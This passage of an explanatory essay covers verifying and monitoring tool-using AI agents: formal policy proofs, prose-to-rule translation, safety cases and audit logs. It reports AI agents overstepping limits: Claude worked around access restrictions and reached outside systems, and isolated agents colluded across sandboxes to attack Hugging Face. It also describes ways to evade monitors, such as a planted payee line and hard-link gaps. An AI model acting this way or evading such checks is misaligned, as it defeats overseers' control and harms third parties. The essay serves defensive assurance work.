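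Two simultaneous requests could also make s differ from the money paid, if the harness checks both before it adds either. The shop needs a second theorem, that the money paid never exceeds s. The shop can prove this only if the harness rejects negative amounts and handles requests one at a time.

### When a wider permission breaks a workflow

Limits that remember earlier calls are also harder to change safely. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, give the example of an agent that may delete two objects, A and B, once each. The monitor (the code that checks each call) goes through the permissions in order and uses up the first one that fits. A developer then widens the first permission:

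| | First permission | Second permission | Delete A, then B | Delete A twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | B, once | A, once | Works | Refused |
| After | A or B, once | A, once | Refused at B | Works |

After the change, deleting A uses up the first permission and leaves none for B. Although the developer only added a permission, the agent can no longer complete a legitimate workflow and can now complete a forbidden one. Comparing single requests would not reveal the loss, because the new list still allows each deletion by itself.

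Agenra, a policy language with a monitor written in Lean, treats safety and preservation separately. Safety means that the policy excludes every forbidden sequence of calls, and preservation means that every sequence that worked under the old policy still works under the new one.

Agenra certifies preservation by pairing the states of the old usage counters with states of the new ones. Lean checks that whenever the old permissions allow a call, the new ones do too, and that the counter states after the call form another valid pair. By induction, the new permissions allow every workflow that the old ones allowed, regardless of length. For simple changes, such as a higher quota, Agenra can use a general theorem instead of building the pairs.

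The researchers tested this on 51 revisions they wrote themselves, which are not a representative sample. Agenra certified all 21 that preserved the old workflows and none of the 30 that didn't. A missing certificate doesn't prove that a workflow is lost, but replaying the calls confirmed a loss for each of these 30.

They also tested a change from Dyad, an open-source app builder that raised its free message quota from five to ten. Agenra certified the increase, but its model of Dyad doesn't restore quota after a failed message or reset it after a set period, as the real app does. The result therefore covers only successful messages, sent one at a time within a single period.

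Suppose an agent may send a report to Alice only once. Allowing a second address lookup does no harm, but allowing a second send breaks that rule. Both changes preserve every old workflow, so tests that replay those workflows would pass after either one. Similarly, if the shop raised its refund limit to $500, every refund that used to work would still work.

### Proofs about shell commands

Unlike a refund request, which states its amount, a shell command may not reveal in its text what it will do. Tether, the system of Sistla and colleagues, therefore runs each command before deciding whether to accept it. The command runs in a disposable layer over the file system, and a proxy holds back its network requests. Tether records the command's requests to the operating system and translates them into abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload". If the policy allows all of these actions, Tether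 makes the command's changes permanent. Otherwise it discards them.

Tether also attaches labels to files and updates them after each action. In one example:

1. The agent uploads a public status report to GitHub, and Tether allows it.
2. The agent copies a confidential inventory over the report. Tether allows this too, but relabels the report as sensitive.
3. The agent repeats the upload command from step 1, and Tether refuses it.

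A permission list that looks only at the command's text can't tell the first step from the third.

Sistla and colleagues used Lean to prove seven theorems about the 24-rule policy in the experiments. For example, they proved that data labelled secret never enters the agent's context if none was there at the start, and that the agent can't gain administrator rights after it has read untrusted data. The theorems cover runs of any length, and their proofs use induction, like the argument about the refund total.

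The team then replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. For comparison, it tested Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model reviews the commands:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode, given Tether's policy as text | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

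The 344 attacks include only those in which Tether could trace and model every action. This excludes runs with background processes or database queries, which Tether can block but can't follow in detail. Of the excluded runs, 28.2% on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other required someone to judge the content, such as by recognising a malicious change to a code file that the agent was allowed to edit. No rule about where data flows can distinguish such a change from a good one. The team had also refined the policy using traces from the benchmarks, so Tether would probably make more mistakes on new tasks.

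The theorems about the policy concern abstract actions, and nobody has proved that Tether always infers the right actions from a command. The theorems therefore can't prevent an attack that the tracing layer fails to report. When the team had another model attack the system, 40% of the attacks succeeded at first. One gap involved hard links, which give one file several names. After three versions, no attacks succeeded in a test with ten tasks.

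### Rules translated from prose

Most organisations write their rules as prose, and somebody has to turn them into a policy that software can enforce. Several recent systems give much of this work to a language model. Their headline results look strong, but they depend on which cases the percentages are calculated over.

#### NOMOS

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a small open model to translate the written policies of two benchmarks into candidate rules. The model produced 79 rules for the airline benchmark that Reddy and colleagues used and 53 for its retail counterpart. Faults would have kept 29 of the airline rules and 7 of the retail rules from working properly. For instance, the model turned an instruction to authenticate the customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the lookup tools that perform the authentication.

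Simple checks against the tool definitions repaired or removed faulty candidate rules. After the system merged duplicates and dropped rules that appeared in too few attempts, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained.

Other faults pass such checks. A telecom policy required the agent to make sure a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model turned this into a rule that forbade payment requests for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues caught the error by applying the rule to old conversations, where it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. The shop could do the same with recorded refunds before it enforces a new rule.

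With the surviving rules in force, the agent broke the policy much less often:

| | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: changes to data that broke the policy | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Airline: tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Retail: changes to data that broke the policy | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |
| Retail: tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |

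The figures with the rules count only changes that the rules allowed. On the airline tasks, violations fell from 234 to 3 partly because the agent made only a third as many changes. It still completed at least as many tasks, which suggests that much of what the rules blocked was unnecessary or wrong. The differences in completed tasks in the table could be due to chance, but the airline agent became significantly better at succeeding two, three or four times in a row.

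The violation counts also depend on a checker that covers 16 airline clauses and 11 retail clauses, not the full policies. The retail checker originally covered nine clauses. Yu and colleagues added two after an audit found violations that the checker had missed, and the measured violation rate with the rules rose from 3.3% to 6.9%. The translated policy had no rule for either of the added clauses.

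Stricter rules can make an agent less useful. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, repairing one rule reduced successful attacks from 15 of 105 to none, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 57.1% to 14.3%.

#### Translation into Cedar

Mondl and colleagues used a model to translate an 88-rule policy for agents that work with medical records into Cedar rules. They checked the Cedar rules for errors and contradictions with Cedar's tools, and used a second model to check whether they matched the prose. Earlier researchers had implemented 23 of the 88 rules by hand.

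Mondl and colleagues applied their Cedar rules to 300 recorded runs on ordinary tasks, in which the agent had followed all 23 handwritten rules. The Cedar rules blocked 167 of the runs (55.7%), which they present as evidence of broader coverage. But in 86 runs the agent tried to write to a patient's record, and the Cedar rules blocked 85 of these. A single rule against all writing would have blocked all 86. They did not measure whether an agent could still do its job under the Cedar rules.

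#### FAVA and ActGov

In FAVA, a language model extracts permissions and data flows from the task, and a solver checks them against a policy. FAVA made the right decision in 90.5% of 801 cases. The right decision was to refuse in 638 of them, so a program that refused everything would have scored 79.7%.

On two of the test sets, OctoBench and OpenAgentSafety, FAVA allowed only 3 of 72 harmless cases. It decided 500 of the 576 cases correctly, fewer than the 504 it would have got right by refusing everything. FAVA made no mistakes on the other 225 cases, but in 190 of them the benchmark supplied the evidence of any violation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues state that the formal guarantee begins only after the extraction, and trace FAVA's errors to that step.

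ActGov also relies on a model for some facts, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent on AgentDyn, the results were:

| Policy | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 76.7% |
| Developed on AgentDyn | 0.7% | 60.0% |
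| Developed on AgentDojo | 0.0% | 10.0% |

The last policy stopped every attack because it blocked nearly everything. A safety proof can't detect this problem, because a policy that refuses every request satisfies any rule about what the agent must not do. Agenra's analysis tool checks for it by labeling a result "vacuous" instead of safe if it finds neither a forbidden run nor a useful one. Similarly, the shop could accept a proof that no refund is excessive only if its solver also finds a refund that the policy allows.

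### What the record has to contain

A rule about earlier events works only if the agent's record contains those events. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, using recorded runs from AgentDojo and STAC, a collection of 483 attacks made up of tool calls that look harmless individually. They wrote five rules, each requiring prior approval for one kind of risky action, such as a payment or a deletion. A monitor then checked the records without running any agent.

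The monitor flagged:

- 1,354 of 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks (70.1%)
- 347 of 483 STAC attacks (71.8%)
- 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%)

A formally verified monitor flagged the same 347 STAC attacks, so better monitoring software would not have helped. The problem was that each AgentDojo run has only one user message, so the user cannot approve anything the agent proposes. The rule "no payment without approval" therefore blocks every payment. In τ-bench, the user replies throughout the conversation, and 52.5% of recorded runs contained an approval before the agent changed any data.

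The same formal method worked better where the record contained more information. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the researchers replaced the rule against unapproved payments with one that flagged only payments to payees absent from earlier account data. The new rule flagged 24% of harmless runs, down from 44%, although there were only 25 such runs. It also detected fewer successful attacks, 70.0% compared with 79.2%.

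This version had a new weakness, because an attacker can write text that ends up in the record. When the researchers planted one line formatted like account data, the monitor accepted the attacker's payee in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. They then changed the rule to trust a payee only if the name was returned by a lookup the agent had actually made. The planted line no longer worked, and detection stayed the same.

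The shop needs the same care with approvals. If its policy accepts the words "approved by a manager" anywhere in the conversation, a customer can fake an approval by typing them. The approval should come from a system that only managers can use, and it should include the order, the amount and, if approvals expire, a time. None of the attack records in the study had real timestamps, so the researchers had to write their own examples to test rules with time limits.

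### What the proofs assume

All of these proofs depend on conditions outside the proof itself.

**The rules express what people want.** For the task of sending Alice a report, an early version of the Agenra policy required the text to come from a tool that removes private fields, but did not require the tool's input to be the report. An attacker's text could go through the same tool and reach Alice without breaking any rule. The researchers added a rule to close the gap, but the monitor could not have detected that the rule was missing.

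**Every action passes through the check, and tools do only what they declare.** The first condition is called complete mediation. The second can fail even when the first holds. In one of Agenra's tests, a tool deleted more objects than it had declared, and the monitor allowed the undeclared deletion.

Formal verification can't prove that the facts a monitor relies on are true. If the company directory returns the wrong address for Alice, Agenra's monitor will work correctly but enforce delivery to that address. The monitor can confirm that a reviewer approved a message, but not that the reviewer was right to approve it.

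The proofs assume that the surrounding code works. Agenra's core runs in Lean, but ordinary Python code translates the policy, passes on the calls and runs the tools. Tether depends on the operating system, the tracing software and the network proxy. AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* describes proofs about a Lean model of Cedar. Sistla and colleagues note that a faster program can run in production, with tests to check that it agrees with the Lean version, and Cedar takes this approach. Those tests give strong evidence that the two match, but don't prove it.

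Even if all four conditions hold, the shop may lack the facts it needs to state the theorem it wants. To prove that it refunds only machines that customers have sent back, it would need the warehouse to record each return and the policy to require that record before a refund. The guarantee would then depend on whoever scans the parcels recording the returns correctly.

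## How do the checks combine into an argument that an agent is safe?

The shop's snapshots, scripted requests, test conversations and proofs each support a different claim. To conclude from them that the agent is safe enough to use, the shop has to explain how they fit together and what they leave out. Safety engineers call this explanation an assurance argument or safety case. It links a safety claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it.

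### The parts of an assurance argument

Engineers often draw these arguments as trees in Goal Structuring Notation. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), which is about having language models review such trees, describes the main parts:

- **Goals** are claims. The one at the top is the main objective of the whole argument.
- **Strategies** summarise how a goal follows from smaller goals.
- **Solutions** are references to evidence, such as a test report.
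- **Context** gives background and sets the scope.
- **Assumptions** are statements that the argument deliberately accepts as true without evidence.
- **Justifications** give the reasoning behind a choice.

The notation also has a mark for a branch that still needs work, so an argument can show its gaps openly.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The top claim is that the agent, including any updates, has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. The case also lists *defeaters*, which are facts that would undo a claim. It argues that a convincing case will be possible once the company has built the planned controls and collected the evidence, not that the agent is ready to deploy.

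The shop could hardly support such a low probability by testing the model alone. In three months, about 45,000 of its customers will ask for more than $200. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of even one unapproved payment is below 1 in 10,000, the shop would need about 1.35 billion test conversations with no unapproved payments. It has to rely on limits in the harness instead. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that assert safety directly from claims that safety holds only under specific constraints, and the shop has to make the second kind.

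### An argument for the shop's agent

Suppose the shop has added three controls to its harness. The payment code caps refunds at $200 per order unless a manager's approval is on record, look_up_order returns only the logged-in customer's orders, and send_email sends only to that customer's address.

The shop would like to claim that for the next three months the agent, including any updates, will pay out only what the shop owes, keep each customer's data private and run no commands on the shop's computers. It can divide this into smaller claims and support five of them:

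1. **The live agent is the one the shop tested.** Snapshot tests and tool-list assertions show that the files in the repository match the approved copies. A comparison of hashes shows that the live service uses those files.
2. **The agent cannot run shell commands.** A scripted model requests one, and the harness refuses. A run with an empty permission list looks for actions that bypass the check, and a linter looks for permissions that are too broad.
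3. **No order receives more than $200 without a recorded approval.** A proof covers every sequence of refunds, and scripted requests confirm that the cap applies on every known route to the payment service.
4. **The tools give a customer's data only to that customer.** Scripted requests for somebody else's order, and for an email to another address, both fail.
5. **Within these limits, the model usually behaves as intended.** Behavioural evaluation measures how often it looks up the order, asks a manager when it should, and avoids promising money it can't pay.

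Other parts of the top claim have no support:

- **The shop owes the refunds of $200 or less.** No system records whether a machine really arrived broken, so the agent could pay $190 to every customer who lies convincingly.
- **Managers approve only refunds that the shop owes.** The harness can confirm that an approval exists but not that it was right.
- **New attacks will not make the model mislead customers.** The controls limit payments and data access, but they don't limit what the agent writes in a reply.
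- **The outside email service keeps messages private.** The shop can check the tool's definition but not what the provider does with the messages.
- **The model will behave next month as it did in the tests.** The provider can change it without notice.

Listing all five as assumptions would make the argument look complete but defeat its purpose, because the first is a large part of what the shop wanted to show. The shop can either collect evidence for the first, for example by having the warehouse record returns, or reduce the top claim to "no more than $200 per order without approval". From the reduced claim, the owners can see that they still have to budget for fraud.

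### When a result expires

Since the top claim covers future updates, today's test results can't keep supporting it for three months. The shop needs a rule for which changes invalidate which results.

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, proposes such a rule for software in fields like healthcare. The framework sorts risks into six categories, such as factual errors, privacy and misuse, and assigns tests to each. From these tests, developers select a small *frozen regression suite* that covers the main workflows and earlier failures. The suite runs automatically after any of these changes:

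- a new model or model provider
- a new prompt template, or a new way of ranking the documents that the system retrieves
- a major update to those documents

The suite compares the new outputs with earlier ones and checks for broken constraints, such as a weakened refusal, without requiring identical text. The team then accepts the update or rolls it back.

Zhou's example is an assistant that answers questions about a clinical research platform. Its triggers don't include tools, permission rules or outside services, all of which matter for an agent that makes payments. Extended to cover them, the rule looks like this:

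| Check | Claim it reaches | Scope | Main assumption | Rerun after a change to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot test | The prompt is as approved | The configurations tested | The live service uses the same text | Prompt; model or tool, if the harness uses it to build the prompt |
| Tool-list assertion | The tools are as approved | The tool list at the time of the test | The list stays the same afterwards | Tool; outside service that supplies tools |
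| Policy linting | The files have none of the listed faults | The files and faults that the linter covers | The linter interprets the files as the harness does | Prompt, tool or permission rule; outside service that supplies tools |
| Scripted forbidden request | The harness refuses the request | The requests and routes tried | No other route avoids the permission check | Tool or permission rule; outside service that helps enforce the rule |
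| Behavioural evaluation | The model behaves as intended at a measured rate | Conversations like those in the test | The model treats real customers as it treats simulated ones | Prompt, model, tool, permission rule or outside service |
| Formal verification | The policy allows no forbidden action | Every case that the mathematical description covers | The description matches the real system | Permission rule; tool or outside service that the proof describes |

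No check in the table shows that the outcome is harmless. The shop has to argue for that from the other claims and from facts about its warehouse, managers and suppliers.

Behavioural evaluation results are no longer valid after any change, because the model's next step depends on everything it reads, including errors and refusals from the harness. For example, if the shop adds a rule that blocks a certain refund, the model might promise the customer a cheque instead. The scripted tests and the proof remain valid when the model changes because they don't depend on how it behaves.

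A change to the harness code can affect any of the checks. In Zhou's framework, unit tests of the guardrails and the prompt-building code run on every code change. Larger evaluations run when a configuration or dependency changes, and their results determine whether a version can go into production.

An outside service may change without any edit that could trigger a test. Zhou also recommends rerunning selected tests on the live configuration at intervals. If the shop does this weekly and the provider changes the model at a random moment, the change goes unnoticed for three and a half days on average. In that time the agent handles about 35,000 conversations, including 1,750 with requests for more than $200.

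A frozen suite makes versions easier to compare because the cases stay the same. But Zhou warns that fixed sets of attack prompts become stale, and recommends adding attacks that testers discover. Developers may also edit the agent's prompt until the suite passes. The suite then no longer resembles a random sample of conversations, and its pass rate overstates how well the agent will do on new ones. The shop could use the frozen suite to compare versions and fresh conversations to estimate the failure rate.

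Results may not carry over to another deployment either. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) matches each piece of evidence to a particular deployment, test suite and distribution of cases, and does not transfer it to others. If the shop opens a branch in Spain and uses the same files there, its snapshots still match, but its 300 English conversations don't support a claim about Spanish customers.

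### Checks that fail together

Passing several checks may add less support than it seems to, because the checks may all depend on the same assumption. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* cites earlier work on "multi-legged" arguments, which support one claim with several lines of evidence. That work explains why different kinds of evidence need not give independent support.

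Suppose each of the shop's checks misses a certain fault 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, two checks both miss it only 1% of the time. Now suppose half of each check's misses have a common cause: 5% of the time, the live service isn't using the files that the checks examined, and all of them miss the fault. The probability that both miss it is then:

0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 / 0.95)² ≈ 5.3%

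Adding a third check of this sort lowers the figure only to 5.0%, and more checks like it can't bring it below that. Testing the shared assumption helps much more. If a comparison of the live files with the tested ones catches nine out of ten mismatches, the chance that it and the original two checks all miss the fault is about 0.8%.

The shop can find its shared assumptions by listing what each piece of evidence depends on and noting what appears most often. All its pre-release checks assume that the live service uses the tested files. The proof about refunds and the scripted refund requests both assume that every payment goes through the payment code. If the nightly job that answers emailed complaints bypasses that code, the proof and the scripted requests still pass, and so does an evaluation that uses only the chat window.

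In two incidents from 2026, assumptions of this kind failed at large AI companies. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around access restrictions, in some cases on sites run by US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

The failed assumption was that an agent with live web access would stay within its limits. Sending scripted forbidden requests to copies of websites could have tested whether the harness enforced those limits or relied on the model to respect them. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. If the cut works, Anthropic no longer needs to trust the model to respect limits on live websites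 in those evaluations.

The other incident involved OpenAI agents. METR, an outside evaluator, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another communicated anyway, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents shared a package repository that, as METR understands it, was not designed to keep its users apart.

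Here the false assumption was that separate sandboxes isolated the agents. A scripted test could have checked this by having one agent leave a harmless marker in each service it could reach and a second agent look for it. Tests of one agent at a time would not have revealed the problem. The failure also undermines any statistics from the affected runs, because the usual formulas assume that runs are independent, and runs whose agents exchange advice are not.

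### What logs add after release

Since checks before release are partial, some failures will occur in use. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, divide the available mechanisms by when they work:

- **Detect.** Before release, a scan can examine code and settings but not what the agent will actually do.
- **Enforce.** While the agent runs, software between the model and the tools can allow a call, block it or hold it for approval, and record the decision.
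- **Recover.** Afterwards, an investigator can reconstruct events, but only from the records that survive.

One example is a company agent that reads customer records and sends an email disclosing something it shouldn't. A scan before release could have warned that the email tool kept no proper log, but it couldn't have shown that a leak would happen.

A log that contains both the database query and the email may still omit steps that an investigator needs to see. For example, a policy check might have blocked the agent's first draft, after which the agent reworded it and a person approved the new version. If the log leaves this out, the investigator can't tell whether the email was routine or a way around the check.

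Nian and colleagues also prove that if the log omits a field that a rule depends on, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent followed the rule. For example, if the shop logs the amount and time of each refund but not the order number, it can't tell whether two $190 refunds went to the same order. Recording more refunds in the same format wouldn't help.

The shop can prevent this with another regression test. A scripted model issues a refund, and the test checks that the log entry contains the order, the amount, the customer, any approval, and the versions of the prompt and model. The version numbers let the shop trace a failure to the test results that should have ruled it out.

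Recording actions as they happen seems practical. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set, and stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls by mistake. If that rate held for the shop and each conversation involved three calls, Aegis would wrongly stop about 360 calls a day.

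Aegis also protects its records. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so altering an entry breaks the chain from there on. Aegis signs the entries because otherwise an intruder could change one and recompute all the later hashes.

Events are much harder to reconstruct without logs. Nian and colleagues report on a method that hides statistical signals in the text agents write, so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote what. When all agent identifiers were removed, the method correctly attributed only 21.5% to 24.5% of the material, though the alternatives correctly attributed at most about 4%.

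The evidence in *Auditable Agents* comes from its authors' own tools, and they acknowledge that they have not fully audited a deployed agent. Their framework also covers only rules that a program can check, such as requiring approval before a payment. Deciding whether a reply was misleading still requires judgement.

Logs can be useful when a check before release has failed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) concerns evaluations that were supposed to have no internet access but did, because of a misconfiguration. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

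Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic could search past activity only because it had stored the transcripts, but the first search shows that a review of logs can miss things.

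Logs help only after the event, so Anthropic has also added enforcement. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

The shop can use its logs to check whether a claim in its argument has failed. One mishandled conversation may still be consistent with the failure rate the shop measured. But a single payment of $380 without approval contradicts the third subclaim, which is supported by a proof. If the proof is valid, one of its assumptions must be false. The shop should then withdraw the argument until it knows which one, because other subclaims may depend on the same assumption.

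Detailed logs also create a new risk because they contain customers' names and addresses. The shop has to restrict access to the logs and delete data it no longer needs. Otherwise, customer data could leak from the logs even if the fourth subclaim holds for the agent's tools.

### Do cheap tests give false confidence?

Critics of static tests, which examine files without running the model, can point out that developers approve new snapshots out of habit. They can also cite a reasonable-looking edit to Claude Code's prompt that reduced its coding quality, and the case of GPT-4o-mini, which broke an airline's rules although the text of those rules never changed. Finally, a manager who sees "all safety tests passed" may conclude that the agent is safe and decide not to pay for an evaluation.

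Defenders reply that in many projects these are the only checks that run on every change, so any argument that an agent is safe has to start from them. Whether a project can run more than these checks on every change depends partly on its budget. Anthropic has promised to evaluate every change to Claude Code's system prompt. At the price that Hasan and colleagues cite, a top model could judge 300 of the shop's conversations for about $24, although running the conversations costs extra.

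A stronger reason to keep the static tests is that the other evidence depends on them. Suppose the shop evaluates its agent on 1 March and releases a new version of its website code on 10 March. The shop can apply the evaluation result to the new version only if the parts that affect the agent's behaviour are still the same. Matching snapshots, tool definitions and permission rules show this for most of the files, with very little effort. They don't show whether the model has changed, so the shop also needs scheduled evaluations.

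Static tests can check that the released prompt is the one that was evaluated, even if developers approve changes without reading them. The team stores a hash of the prompt with the results of each evaluation. If somebody edits the prompt and accepts the new snapshot without looking, the snapshot test passes, but the prompt's hash no longer matches the stored one. The build server can then block the release until the evaluation has run again.

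Not every claim needs this support. The shop could test its refund cap every day by requesting an excessive refund for a dummy order on the live service, without comparing any files. But it can't test the model's behaviour in thousands of different conversations this way, so it has to rely on earlier evaluations and on evidence that little has changed since.

A team needs static tests to know which version of the agent its other evidence describes, as their defenders argue. But critics are right that these tests give false confidence when a developer cites them as evidence of good behaviour. Much of the confusion comes from how the result is labelled. If the build server reports "prompt and tools match the version evaluated on 1 March" instead of "safety tests passed", the manager can see when the model's behaviour was last measured and ask whether that is recent enough.
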